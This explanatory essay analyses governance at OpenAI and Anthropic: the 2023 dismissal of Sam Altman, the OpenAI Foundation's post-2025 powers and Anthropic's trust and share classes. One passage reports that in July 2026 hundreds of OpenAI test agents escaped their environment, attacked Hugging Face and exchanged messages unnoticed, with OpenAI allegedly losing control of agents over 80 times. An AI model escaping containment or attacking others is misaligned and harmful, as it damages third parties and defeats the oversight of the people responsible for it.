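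In 2026, Toner and McCauley gave their reasons for dismissing Altman at the trial of a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder, accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Toner cited "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause, Fortune (2026) reported. McCauley said the directors had "buckets of concerns" and doubted they could trust what he told them, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Both women had learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on social media. Altman said the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but acknowledged he probably hadn't emailed the directors about the release.

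Accounts differ on whether safety was also a reason. Fried and Reiter, relying on news reports, think it was at least part of the reason. But Bret Taylor, who became chair after the crisis, said a review by the law firm WilmerHale had traced the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to worries about product safety or security (OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024)). The two explanations overlap. One of the memo's complaints was that Altman had misled Murati, the chief technology officer, about the safety review of the GPT-4 Turbo model. A board that believed this would have reason to doubt both the chief executive's honesty and whether it would hear about a dangerous model in time.

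Microsoft's executives had a less flattering theory of the board's motives. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told colleagues that Sutskever "had been increasingly at odds with his boss", according to an email published by Internal Tech Emails (2026). Satya Nadella, the chief executive, testified that there may have been some "jealousies". Neither man had seen the board's evidence when he formed this view, and the board's refusal to share it probably encouraged such guesses.

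### From Friday to Tuesday

On Thursday night the four directors told Mira Murati that she would be interim chief executive. She called Nadella and Scott on Friday, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. At noon the directors dismissed him on a video call and published a statement saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". The statement gave no examples. They also removed Brockman from the board. He resigned from the company within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a few other researchers.

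Microsoft said publicly that day that it remained committed to OpenAI and to Murati. Employees were already contacting Altman and Brockman to say they would resign too. Scott described these employees that weekend as a "whole horde". McCauley testified that the directors heard Altman and Brockman were calling staff to say, "There's been an evil coup."

At 7.42 on Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman that he had an idea. By the evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., where Altman and his colleagues could work. Thrive Capital, other investors and OpenAI's senior managers were campaigning for his return. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the board that its duty couldn't be to let the company die. According to Sutskever's testimony, Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. He said that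 she had put it even more directly, and that he disagreed.

That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. Sutskever recalled a proposal for Anthropic to take over OpenAI's leadership, and a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, the siblings who run Anthropic. He opposed the idea, but remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Toner publicly denied this, and Marketing AI Institute quotes her as saying that she had not made the call happen and that he was wrong about the other directors' support. Both agree that a call took place. Sutskever said the talks ended almost at once because of practical obstacles Anthropic had raised. One may have been that a merger would probably have needed Microsoft's approval.

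Meanwhile, Murati was trying to bring Altman and Brockman back. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff that dismissing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". That night Nadella announced that Altman, Brockman and colleagues would join Microsoft to lead a new research team. Like Murati, Shear proved an unreliable ally for the board. He threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

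On Monday, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever signed it too and publicly regretted his part in the dismissal. He later testified that he hadn't expected the staff to "feel strongly either way".

On Tuesday, while negotiating his return, Altman texted Microsoft's executives to ask whom they would accept as directors. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and to the investor Bing Gordon, who had ties to Amazon. Scott's answer on Greene was "strong, strong no", which GeekWire used as the title of its article. Altman then proposed a three-person board of Taylor, D'Angelo and the former US treasury secretary Larry Summers. Altman would return as chief executive but not as a director, and Taylor would oversee an investigation. OpenAI announced the deal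 that night. Nadella later testified that Altman had started the discussions about directors and that the board could have ignored Nadella's suggestions.

Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo still had three of the four remaining votes after Sutskever changed sides, and nobody had the power to vote them out. No court could have ruled in so short a time. They agreed to Altman's return because almost nobody was still willing to run the company with them.

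### The share sale and Microsoft's offer

When the board dismissed Altman, employees were hoping to sell some of their shares to outside investors. The sale to Thrive closed in February 2024 at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion in the previous sale. *Amoral Drift* calls this a rise of nearly 300%, but it is about 176%. During the crisis, some investors were pulling out of the purchase and considering whether to value OpenAI's equity at zero. Investors could not vote against the board, but employees would lose a great deal of money if investors stopped buying.

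Microsoft was ready to replace the unvested shares that OpenAI employees would forfeit by leaving. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had put the cost of hiring the whole team, including matching their pay and unvested equity, at about $25 billion. That is an average of about $32 million for each of the 770 employees, though some would have received far more than others. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged at the trial an offer of up to $29 billion. The figures may differ because the first was an estimate and the second a limit.

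In the earlier example of Calder's engineers, each engineer with a guaranteed job elsewhere would leave if she expected more than a quarter of her colleagues to go. If the new employer also replaced her shares, so that leaving was worth 9 and staying at an intact company was worth 10, the threshold would fall to one in twelve, or about 64 people at OpenAI. The staff may not have known how generous Microsoft intended to be, but they knew from its public offer that they could go together.

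People were threatening to resign before Nadella announced the offer, so it did not start the revolt, but it may well have decided how the revolt ended. Toner testified that it "changed the calculus" for the directors about how best to serve the nonprofit's mission, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*. Her testimony helps to explain her remark about the company's destruction. Closing OpenAI might serve the mission, but not if the staff carried on their work at Microsoft.

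Microsoft could offer OpenAI's researchers almost everything they needed to continue their work. It had licensed OpenAI's technology commercially since 2019 and supplied the computers. Altman had told an interviewer in June 2023 that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off. Around the time of the dismissal, Nadella said in an interview that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". At the trial he explained that he had meant the technology, and that Microsoft would have kept its position in it even if OpenAI had imploded (Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*). Unlike the chef in Hart and Moore's example, who needed one particular yacht to cook on, OpenAI's researchers could have continued their work at Microsoft.

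Microsoft's influence had grown with each investment. Murati wrote in her 2022 notes that the goal people at OpenAI mentioned most that year was $100 million in revenue. She testified that Altman had told her this goal was important for keeping Microsoft's funding.

But Microsoft also depended on OpenAI. Nadella testified that it couldn't afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, and had taken on "a massive dependency", GeekWire reported. A memo to Microsoft's board in January 2023 had projected a return of $92 billion on its investments. Cutting off the servers would have damaged Microsoft's own products. The texts GeekWire describes contain an offer of jobs but no threat to cut off the servers. Nadella said hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that he was more afraid of losing them to a competitor.

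He also denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. Fried and Reiter, citing a Bloomberg report from that weekend, write that Microsoft pressed hard for it in private. Both could be true, since Microsoft hardly needed to demand anything once OpenAI's staff could leave for jobs at Microsoft.

### A board that explained nothing

The directors had time to prepare a better case. According to OpenAI's summary of the review, WilmerHale found that they had acted on "an abridged timeframe", without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. It also found that the dismissal was within their broad discretion, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

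In his testimony, Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He said that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati. The memo suggested that the directors speak to several other executives, but he had not spoken to them himself and did not know whether anyone else had. He had not checked what Murati told him about Altman's previous job because he "fully believed" her. He also did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through its safety review.

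The board may have stayed silent partly because publishing its evidence would have meant relying on second-hand stories and exposing Murati as their main source. She agreed with much of the criticism of Altman. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she said in recorded testimony for the 2026 trial that Altman was "creating chaos" and had at times deceived her. Yet in November 2023 she worked for his return. The board seems to have assumed that an executive who complained about Altman would also want to replace him.

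Market Basket's directors also promoted an insider, but they had spent months preparing and suspended their chief executive's closest allies on the same day. OpenAI's directors gave Murati, the insider they promoted, less than a day's notice. They removed Brockman from the board but did not try to stop him from organising the staff. Altman and Brockman then had the whole weekend to give their account of events, while the board offered only one sentence about candour.

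None of the witnesses is neutral. Toner and McCauley were defending their own decision, and Microsoft was a defendant in the case in which Nadella testified. Sutskever still had a stake in OpenAI, which he put at about $7 billion in 2026, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), and he thought OpenAI was probably paying for his lawyer. WilmerHale had access to far more evidence, but OpenAI published only a summary, and the firm worked for a committee of directors who had joined as part of the deal to bring Altman back. The criticism of the board's preparation is still fairly reliable, because Sutskever was criticising a decision he had wanted and helped to make.

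### Did the staff act for money?

*Amoral Drift* argues that OpenAI had protected its board from shareholders when the threat came from other people. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the way companies with many small shareholders lose their social commitments. A shareholder who would prefer a clean company may still sell to a bidder who plans to make it dirtier and more profitable, since her few shares won't decide the outcome. Directors who fear such a bid therefore adopt the dirtier strategy themselves. The usual remedy is to move power from shareholders to the board or a foundation, as OpenAI did.

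But a young company has little cash, so it pays employees and sometimes suppliers partly in shares. The note calls them "superstakeholders", because they want profit as much as other shareholders do and can also cripple the company by leaving. Employees who receive only a salary tend to favour caution, since they could lose their jobs if a gamble fails. An AI researcher with valuable shares gains if the gamble succeeds and can easily find other work if it doesn't. Taking votes away from shareholders doesn't change superstakeholders' desire for profit or their power to leave, and neither the staff nor Microsoft needed voting rights to bring Altman back.

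This describes the staff's power well, but it is less convincing about their motives. The note acknowledges that its account of what happened is speculative. Many employees may have been loyal to Altman, or angry with a board that wouldn't explain itself. The first people to contact Altman and Brockman were "expressing loyalty to them", in Scott's words. Sutskever, who had no such loyalty, testified that he wasn't worried about his shares that Saturday. He and Murati both distrusted Altman, but their motive seems to have been neither money nor loyalty, because they had apparently concluded that OpenAI would fall apart without him.

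Money alone also doesn't explain why the staff wanted Altman in particular. A capable successor might have protected the share price just as well if everyone had stayed. The shares were in danger mainly because colleagues were threatening to leave and investors were hesitating, so an employee who cared only about money had reason to sign once enough loyal colleagues had. The letter therefore doesn't show who signed out of loyalty, who signed to protect their shares and who signed to avoid being one of the last 70 who hadn't.

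A board in this position would want to know which group was largest. Publishing good reasons could win over people who distrust the board, but would do little to persuade people who stood to lose several million dollars. *Amoral Drift* suggests making some of the staff's shares depend on safety results, but notes that such awards usually pay out after three years, while some dangers could take decades to appear, and that the directors measuring safety might themselves have drifted. The company could instead pay staff in cash, raised by selling bonds that it would not have to repay if it met its social goals, but few investors would want to buy such bonds.

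### What the directors got in return

The directors won some concessions. Altman and Brockman both lost their board seats, and Altman had to accept an investigation. Taylor and Summers were also not simply Altman's friends. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned Altman that Summers, whom Smith called "mercurial", would be deciding his future. Altman replied that he would accept this because he wanted to save the company.

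These gains lasted less than four months. WilmerHale's lawyers examined 30,000 documents, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024), and in March 2024 the directors overseeing the review expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman. Altman rejoined the board that month, along with new directors including Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation whom Nadella had suggested in November. Microsoft also gained a non-voting observer on the board, which OpenAI had announced when Altman returned as chief executive, but gave up the place in 2024 amid concerns about competition law.

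The new directors had more experience of running large organisations than the people they replaced, but Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that they lacked "the same kind of safety experience". When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why he had suggested nobody with a safety background, Nadella said he hadn't thought safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up".

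Fried and Reiter count the episode as a second case of double trouble, in which the board nearly wiped out the investors and also set back its own mission. They point out that the researchers most concerned with safety later left, some to start possible competitors. The threat to investors is hard to dispute, but the damage to the mission is less certain because some of those researchers might have left anyway. Sutskever, who founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, says he had a new research idea that was better suited to a new company.

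### What might have made the dismissal hold

The easiest improvement would have been a proper inquiry by an outside law firm, which could have interviewed the executives named in Sutskever's memo and let Altman answer. The board would then have had reasons to give the staff on Friday afternoon, or would have learned that its case was weaker than it thought. Sutskever feared that Altman would stop any inquiry he heard about. But Sutskever and the outside directors already had the four votes they needed, and could have suspended Altman on full pay while the lawyers worked, as Market Basket later did with Demoulas.

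The directors also needed a successor who agreed with them. Murati was the obvious candidate, but before voting they should have asked her to commit to defending the decision in public, and stopped if she refused. They could also have waited until the employees' share sale was complete. Staff who had already sold some of their shares would have had less to fear from a difficult few months, though they would still have held the rest.

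Microsoft would have been harder to win over. Nadella complained that he never got a specific explanation, and a confidential briefing might have kept him neutral for a few days. He was texting Altman within a day of the dismissal, so warning him early would have risked Altman learning of the plan. Briefing him on the day of the dismissal would have been safer, but it would not have changed Microsoft's interests. The company expected to earn tens of billions of dollars from OpenAI and wanted above all to keep the team together. Unless the directors could persuade most of the staff to stay, Microsoft had good reason to side with Altman, because the staff would follow him.

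## The OpenAI Foundation's powers since the 2025 restructuring

The directors who joined OpenAI's board after the failed dismissal could still remove Altman without asking any investor. In 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, reviewed the plan for a year, and OpenAI agreed under pressure from them to leave the nonprofit in charge. In the new structure, announced on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC.

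### Two kinds of shares

The Foundation's wealth and its control come from different shares. The Foundation owned 26% of OpenAI Group's equity when the restructuring closed, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft had roughly 27%, and employees and other investors had the remaining 47%. Investors' profits are no longer capped. The Foundation also has a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

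The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of stock, Class N. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), Bonta's agreement with the nonprofit, says that the holder of this stock has the "sole" power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. The holder can also remove directors, but the memorandum doesn't call that power "sole", so somebody else may have it too. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or its main assets, issue more Class N stock, or create most kinds of new shares that could vote on directors. Because Class N stock is separate from the Foundation's 26% stake, the Foundation could sell that entire stake and still choose the board, as Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*.

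The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. When OpenAI Group's directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. On other matters they must balance the two, as directors of a public benefit corporation usually must. Which duty applies therefore depends on what counts as "safety and security", which the company's charter doesn't define, according to Bracy.

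The memorandum also addresses the lack of staff that makes many foundations weak. OpenAI Group must give the Foundation, free of charge, the people and technology it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

### What the attorneys general can enforce

Bonta can take disputes under the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without his consent. The Foundation must give him 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or mission, a weakening of its Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. He can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the proposal. But the memorandum gives him no veto, so he would have to use the three weeks to negotiate or go to court.

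The other party to the memorandum is the Foundation, not OpenAI Group. If the company broke one of the promises, Bonta would apparently have to make the Foundation use its powers to remedy the breach. The lawyer who signed for the Foundation worked for the company.

Jennings set similar conditions in return for not objecting. Under Delaware law she represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Members of the public can't sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose, but Jennings could presumably sue the Foundation for neglecting its own. She is also entitled to advance notice of significant governance changes.

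Private challengers have had less success. Gioino reported that a federal jury ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026 in his suit over OpenAI's charitable mission. The two attorneys general are therefore the outsiders best placed to hold the Foundation to its promises.

### How the Foundation has used its powers

The best evidence that the safety committee has any effect comes from that trial. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. OpenAI hasn't said which models were delayed or for how long. Kolter said nobody had pushed back, which could mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or that it has asked only for delays they could easily tolerate. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, the committee has not permanently stopped a profitable product.

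In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on unreleased OpenAI models escaped from the company's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. The committee can halt releases, but that power was no help here because OpenAI hadn't released the models. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, but it depends on the company to tell it what is happening. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of critics, reports that OpenAI staff had noticed agents exchanging messages in May without understanding what this meant. Nobody has said publicly whether the committee heard about the messages.

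The same review found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to oversee the company. The committee consists of part-time directors, and in September the Foundation still had no chief executive. The Foundation may be using its right to borrow OpenAI Group's staff, but the contract is not public, and borrowed staff would be overseeing their own employer. Although the Foundation can veto releases, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that it is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

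On 17 November Bonta sued over the attack under state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and obstructing his investigation. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The defendants include the Foundation as well as the company, so Bonta is now opposing the Foundation in court even though he might have to help it in a fight with management.

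### Nine directors on both boards

When OpenAI restructured, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI said this would "avoid fragmented governance". It promised the attorneys general that within a year a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board. In July 2026 it added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a financial company that is an OpenAI customer.

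The second separate director, Paul Christiano, joined on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and then worked on AI safety for the US government. He also joined the safety committee, and like Kolter he may attend OpenAI Group's board meetings but not vote. The OpenAI Foundation said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Christiano is unusually well qualified because he can judge technical claims for himself and has said publicly that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

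He and Kolter are still only two of the Foundation's eleven directors. The other nine sit on both boards, well above the limit of two in Hansmann and Thomsen's measure of managerial distance. To overrule OpenAI Group, these nine would often have to reverse decisions they made as its directors.

The critics' *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), published a year after the restructuring, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It also lists conflicts of interest, such as the $20 billion contract OpenAI signed with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares in Cerebras. Lévesque's *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026) argues that all the leading AI companies, whatever their structure, put money first when it conflicts with their mission.

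OpenAI defends the arrangement by saying that it has "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry", and that shared directors keep the mission and the business moving together. It can also point out that it has kept its promise about the second director. These points don't easily answer the critics' complaint about overlap, because the memorandum requires so little. Kolter's two delays count against the strongest version of Lévesque's argument, though it is hard to say how much without knowing what they cost.

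Fried has the opposite worry. He told Gioino that the directors are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023". He doubts the present board will do anything drastic, but a future board might. Both views can be right, since the board has sweeping powers and its current members have little inclination to use them against management.

### What the Foundation could lose

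At the end of 2025, the Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Of this, $140.2 billion was equity and the rest was rights to more shares. The Foundation gave away about $41 million that year, though it has promised to spend $25 billion in total on curing diseases and protecting society from the risks of AI.

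This wealth could make the Foundation more cautious than the earlier board. In 2023, Toner could argue that destroying the company might be consistent with the mission. If a dismissal now halved OpenAI's value, the Foundation would lose more than $80 billion, about 2,000 times what it gave away in 2025. A director who cared about the mission could oppose a dismissal for that reason alone. The Foundation could reduce the problem by selling some of its shares, since it would keep its Class N stock.

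A public offering could put more pressure on the Foundation's powers. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026 and now expects to list in the first half of 2027. Meanwhile, it is trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It had wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors were less interested than it had hoped. Fried told Gioino that if the structure made a listing difficult, he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contract will survive the offering.

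### Microsoft's rights and the other suppliers

Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement in April 2026. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. Microsoft remains OpenAI's main cloud provider and receives a share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total. OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud company.

OpenAI also gets computing power from Google's cloud, and in February it said it would buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in return. Microsoft is still hard to replace, because in October 2025 OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. But Altman's 2023 remark that OpenAI would be "effectively paralyzed" without Microsoft is probably less true now.

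A break with OpenAI would also hurt Microsoft. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reported that OpenAI brought in $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total.

### Dismissing the chief executive today

OpenAI Group's board would normally decide whether to dismiss Altman, and five of its nine votes would be enough. Kolter and Christiano vote on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. If they wanted to dismiss him and persuaded only four other directors, they would have six of the eleven votes at the Foundation but only four of the nine at the company. The six could still use the Class N stock to replace company directors who disagreed, and the new board could then dismiss him. That takes one more step than in 2023, when four of six votes were enough. The votes would also be harder to get, because only one of the four directors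 who dismissed Altman then, D'Angelo, is still on the board.

If OpenAI Group's directors dismissed Sam Altman now, their reason would matter more than it did in 2023. They would have to ignore the effect on the share price if it were a safety decision, but would also have to weigh stockholders' interests if they just no longer trusted him. People disagreed about which reason applied in 2023, and under the present rules such a disagreement could end up in court.

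Staff could leave as easily as before, and with a listing planned they would have even more money at stake. Hiring them all would be much harder. In 2023 Microsoft estimated that this would cost $25 billion, a little under a third of OpenAI's value at the time. The same fraction of a $1.25 trillion valuation is about $390 billion. This comparison is rough, since the workforce and its share of the company have changed, but it suggests that nobody could make everyone the same offer again. A rival could still hire the few hundred people OpenAI would miss most, and Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Anthropic would all have reason to try.

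Those who left would want the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. OpenAI Group owns them, and the Foundation could block their sale. If the leavers founded a new company, it would have to train its own models, which would take time and a lot of money. Microsoft might not have to start from scratch, because its licence covers OpenAI's models and it presumably has access to the weights of at least those it sells. It is unclear from the companies' summary of the agreement whether Microsoft could use those weights to build successors without OpenAI's help. If it could, the Foundation would face much the same re-formation problem as in 2023.

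A court or attorney general would probably act too late to help either side. The Foundation needn't warn California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, before replacing directors or a chief executive. He took about four months to sue over the Hugging Face attack. He could ask for an emergency order much sooner, as Pennsylvania's attorney general did to stop the sale of Hershey, but no order could make researchers stay. If the two sides disputed who was validly on OpenAI Group's board, even a fast Delaware case would take a couple of months.

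OpenAI's promises to the states would help more once the Foundation started to lose control. Under pressure from staff and investors, its directors could no longer give up the Class N stock or merge OpenAI with a rival over a weekend, because California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, would be entitled to 21 days' notice. But in 2023 the board agreed to new directors without surrendering any of the nonprofit's legal powers, and the California memorandum doesn't require notice before the Foundation changes its board.

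## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, founders' share and employee votes

None of the four trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust sits on the company's board, whereas nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee. The Trust owns one share, which has no financial value but lets it elect most of Anthropic's directors. However, Anthropic's founders have controlled a majority of the other votes since the company listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Founders and employees can apparently override the Trust if they act together.

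### How the Trust works

The Trust is a purpose trust, so its trustees answer to no beneficiaries. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) set out the design three weeks before OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. The trustees would hold a special class of shares, Class T, that would let them elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, and finally three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising targets.

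Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it expected the trustees to focus on extreme events and stay out of daily decisions and ordinary commercial strategy. For example, they could make sure that the company's leaders had reason to check future models for catastrophic risks, even if doing so might let a rival release a model first.

Anthropic says existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", so the company has some say in who oversees it, though apparently no veto. Trustees hold no shares in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms, so colleagues who dislike a trustee can decline to renew the appointment, as Mehli Mistry's colleagues did at the Tata trusts.

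The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major steps. These include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and a change in who owns most of the shares, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) reports that the Trust can stop the company's decisions. But according to Anthropic's prospectus, the trustees have no authority over strategy or day-to-day management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). To stop a decision, they would presumably have to persuade or replace the directors they elected.

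### Who holds the seats

The board now has seven seats, and the Trust can fill four. It seems to have gained a majority on 14 April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis. It lost that majority in May, when Jay Kreps, another director it had chosen, resigned. His seat was still empty in early October, so the Trust had chosen three of the six directors. Under the charter then in force, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

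The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes the Trust's directors as a majority of the "authorized" members of the board, a count that includes empty seats. A body that appoints directors to protect a company's mission can therefore lose its majority of sitting directors by being slow to fill a vacancy, even if no one challenges its rights.

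Besides Narasimhan, the Trust's directors are Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a White House official in the first Trump administration. The board's other three members in October were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and the investor Yasmin Razavi. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

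The Trust itself has five seats, one of them empty. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names the four trustees:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the US government on national security

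Bernanke and Stubbs joined in or shortly before the second half of 2026, so half the trustees have had only months to get to know the company.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". He has a point, since none of the four trustees made their name in AI safety, whereas the OpenAI Foundation recently recruited Paul Christiano. The trustees are probably well equipped to notice if management is hiding something. In a dispute over whether a model is dangerous, however, they would need somebody else to explain the evidence, and most of the people who could do that work for Anthropic.

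The public can see little of what the trustees have done with their powers beyond appointing directors. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with about two pages of commentary from them. The company intends to publish a report every year, although Delaware law requires one only every two years, and only for stockholders.

### Five classes of shares

Since the offering, Anthropic's stock has come in five classes, which separate money from votes almost completely.

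| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other ordinary investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
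| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes most of the directors | None |

If a holder of Class N shares sells them to someone with whom it has no ties, they turn into Class A shares. Anthropic's charitable fund also received 846.8 million of the Class N shares, which is roughly 5% of the company. Amazon and Google can therefore own a large part of Anthropic without being able to vote against its management, though they can put pressure on it in other ways.

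The percentages for Classes F and T apply to different votes. The Trust alone elects four of the board's seven directors, using its Class T share. With their Class F share, the founders decide almost everything else that stockholders vote on, including who the other three directors are.

### The founders' share

In September 2026, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the founders' share, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Its stated reason, quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), was that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The share belongs to Founder LLC, a company owned by seven co-founders: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann is not a member, though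 *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it was "still fair" to call him a co-founder.

Founder control is common among technology companies. Of the 31 that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures Lichtenberg cites. Anthropic's version is unusual because it doesn't depend on how much the founders own. Each of the seven has about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83, and together they own about a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of this. A founder who gave away 98% would still have a say in how Founder LLC votes, and issuing more stock to the public can't dilute the 50.1%.

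Dario Amodei can also vote the shares of charitable stockholders under two irrevocable proxies included in the exhibits to the prospectus, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

Founder LLC votes its share as a majority of the continuing founders decide, which takes four founders while all seven are still members. If no majority can agree, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. For example, if the founders were deadlocked over a proposal that 70% of Class A votes supported, 70% of the founders' share would also be voted in favour, and the proposal would pass. Investors would have decided the result, although according to the prospectus they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

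The founders' share expires once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Until then it keeps its full 50.1%, however few founders remain. If only three remained, any two of them, possibly a brother and sister, could control the general vote.

After the founders' share expires, ordinary stockholders will elect the minority of directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. KSL reports that the board will also divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so an investor who bought most of the Class A shares would need more than one annual election to replace all of those directors. The Trust currently shares power with the founders, whom it may one day need to dismiss, but Mowshowitz concludes that it will run Anthropic once enough of them have left.

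### The employees' votes

Class E stock is the most original part of the structure because it gives formal authority to employees, the group that decided the outcome at OpenAI in 2023. Anthropic issues it to employees other than the co-founders. The stock has no financial value, and an employee who goes to work for a competitor loses it, according to Rijo.

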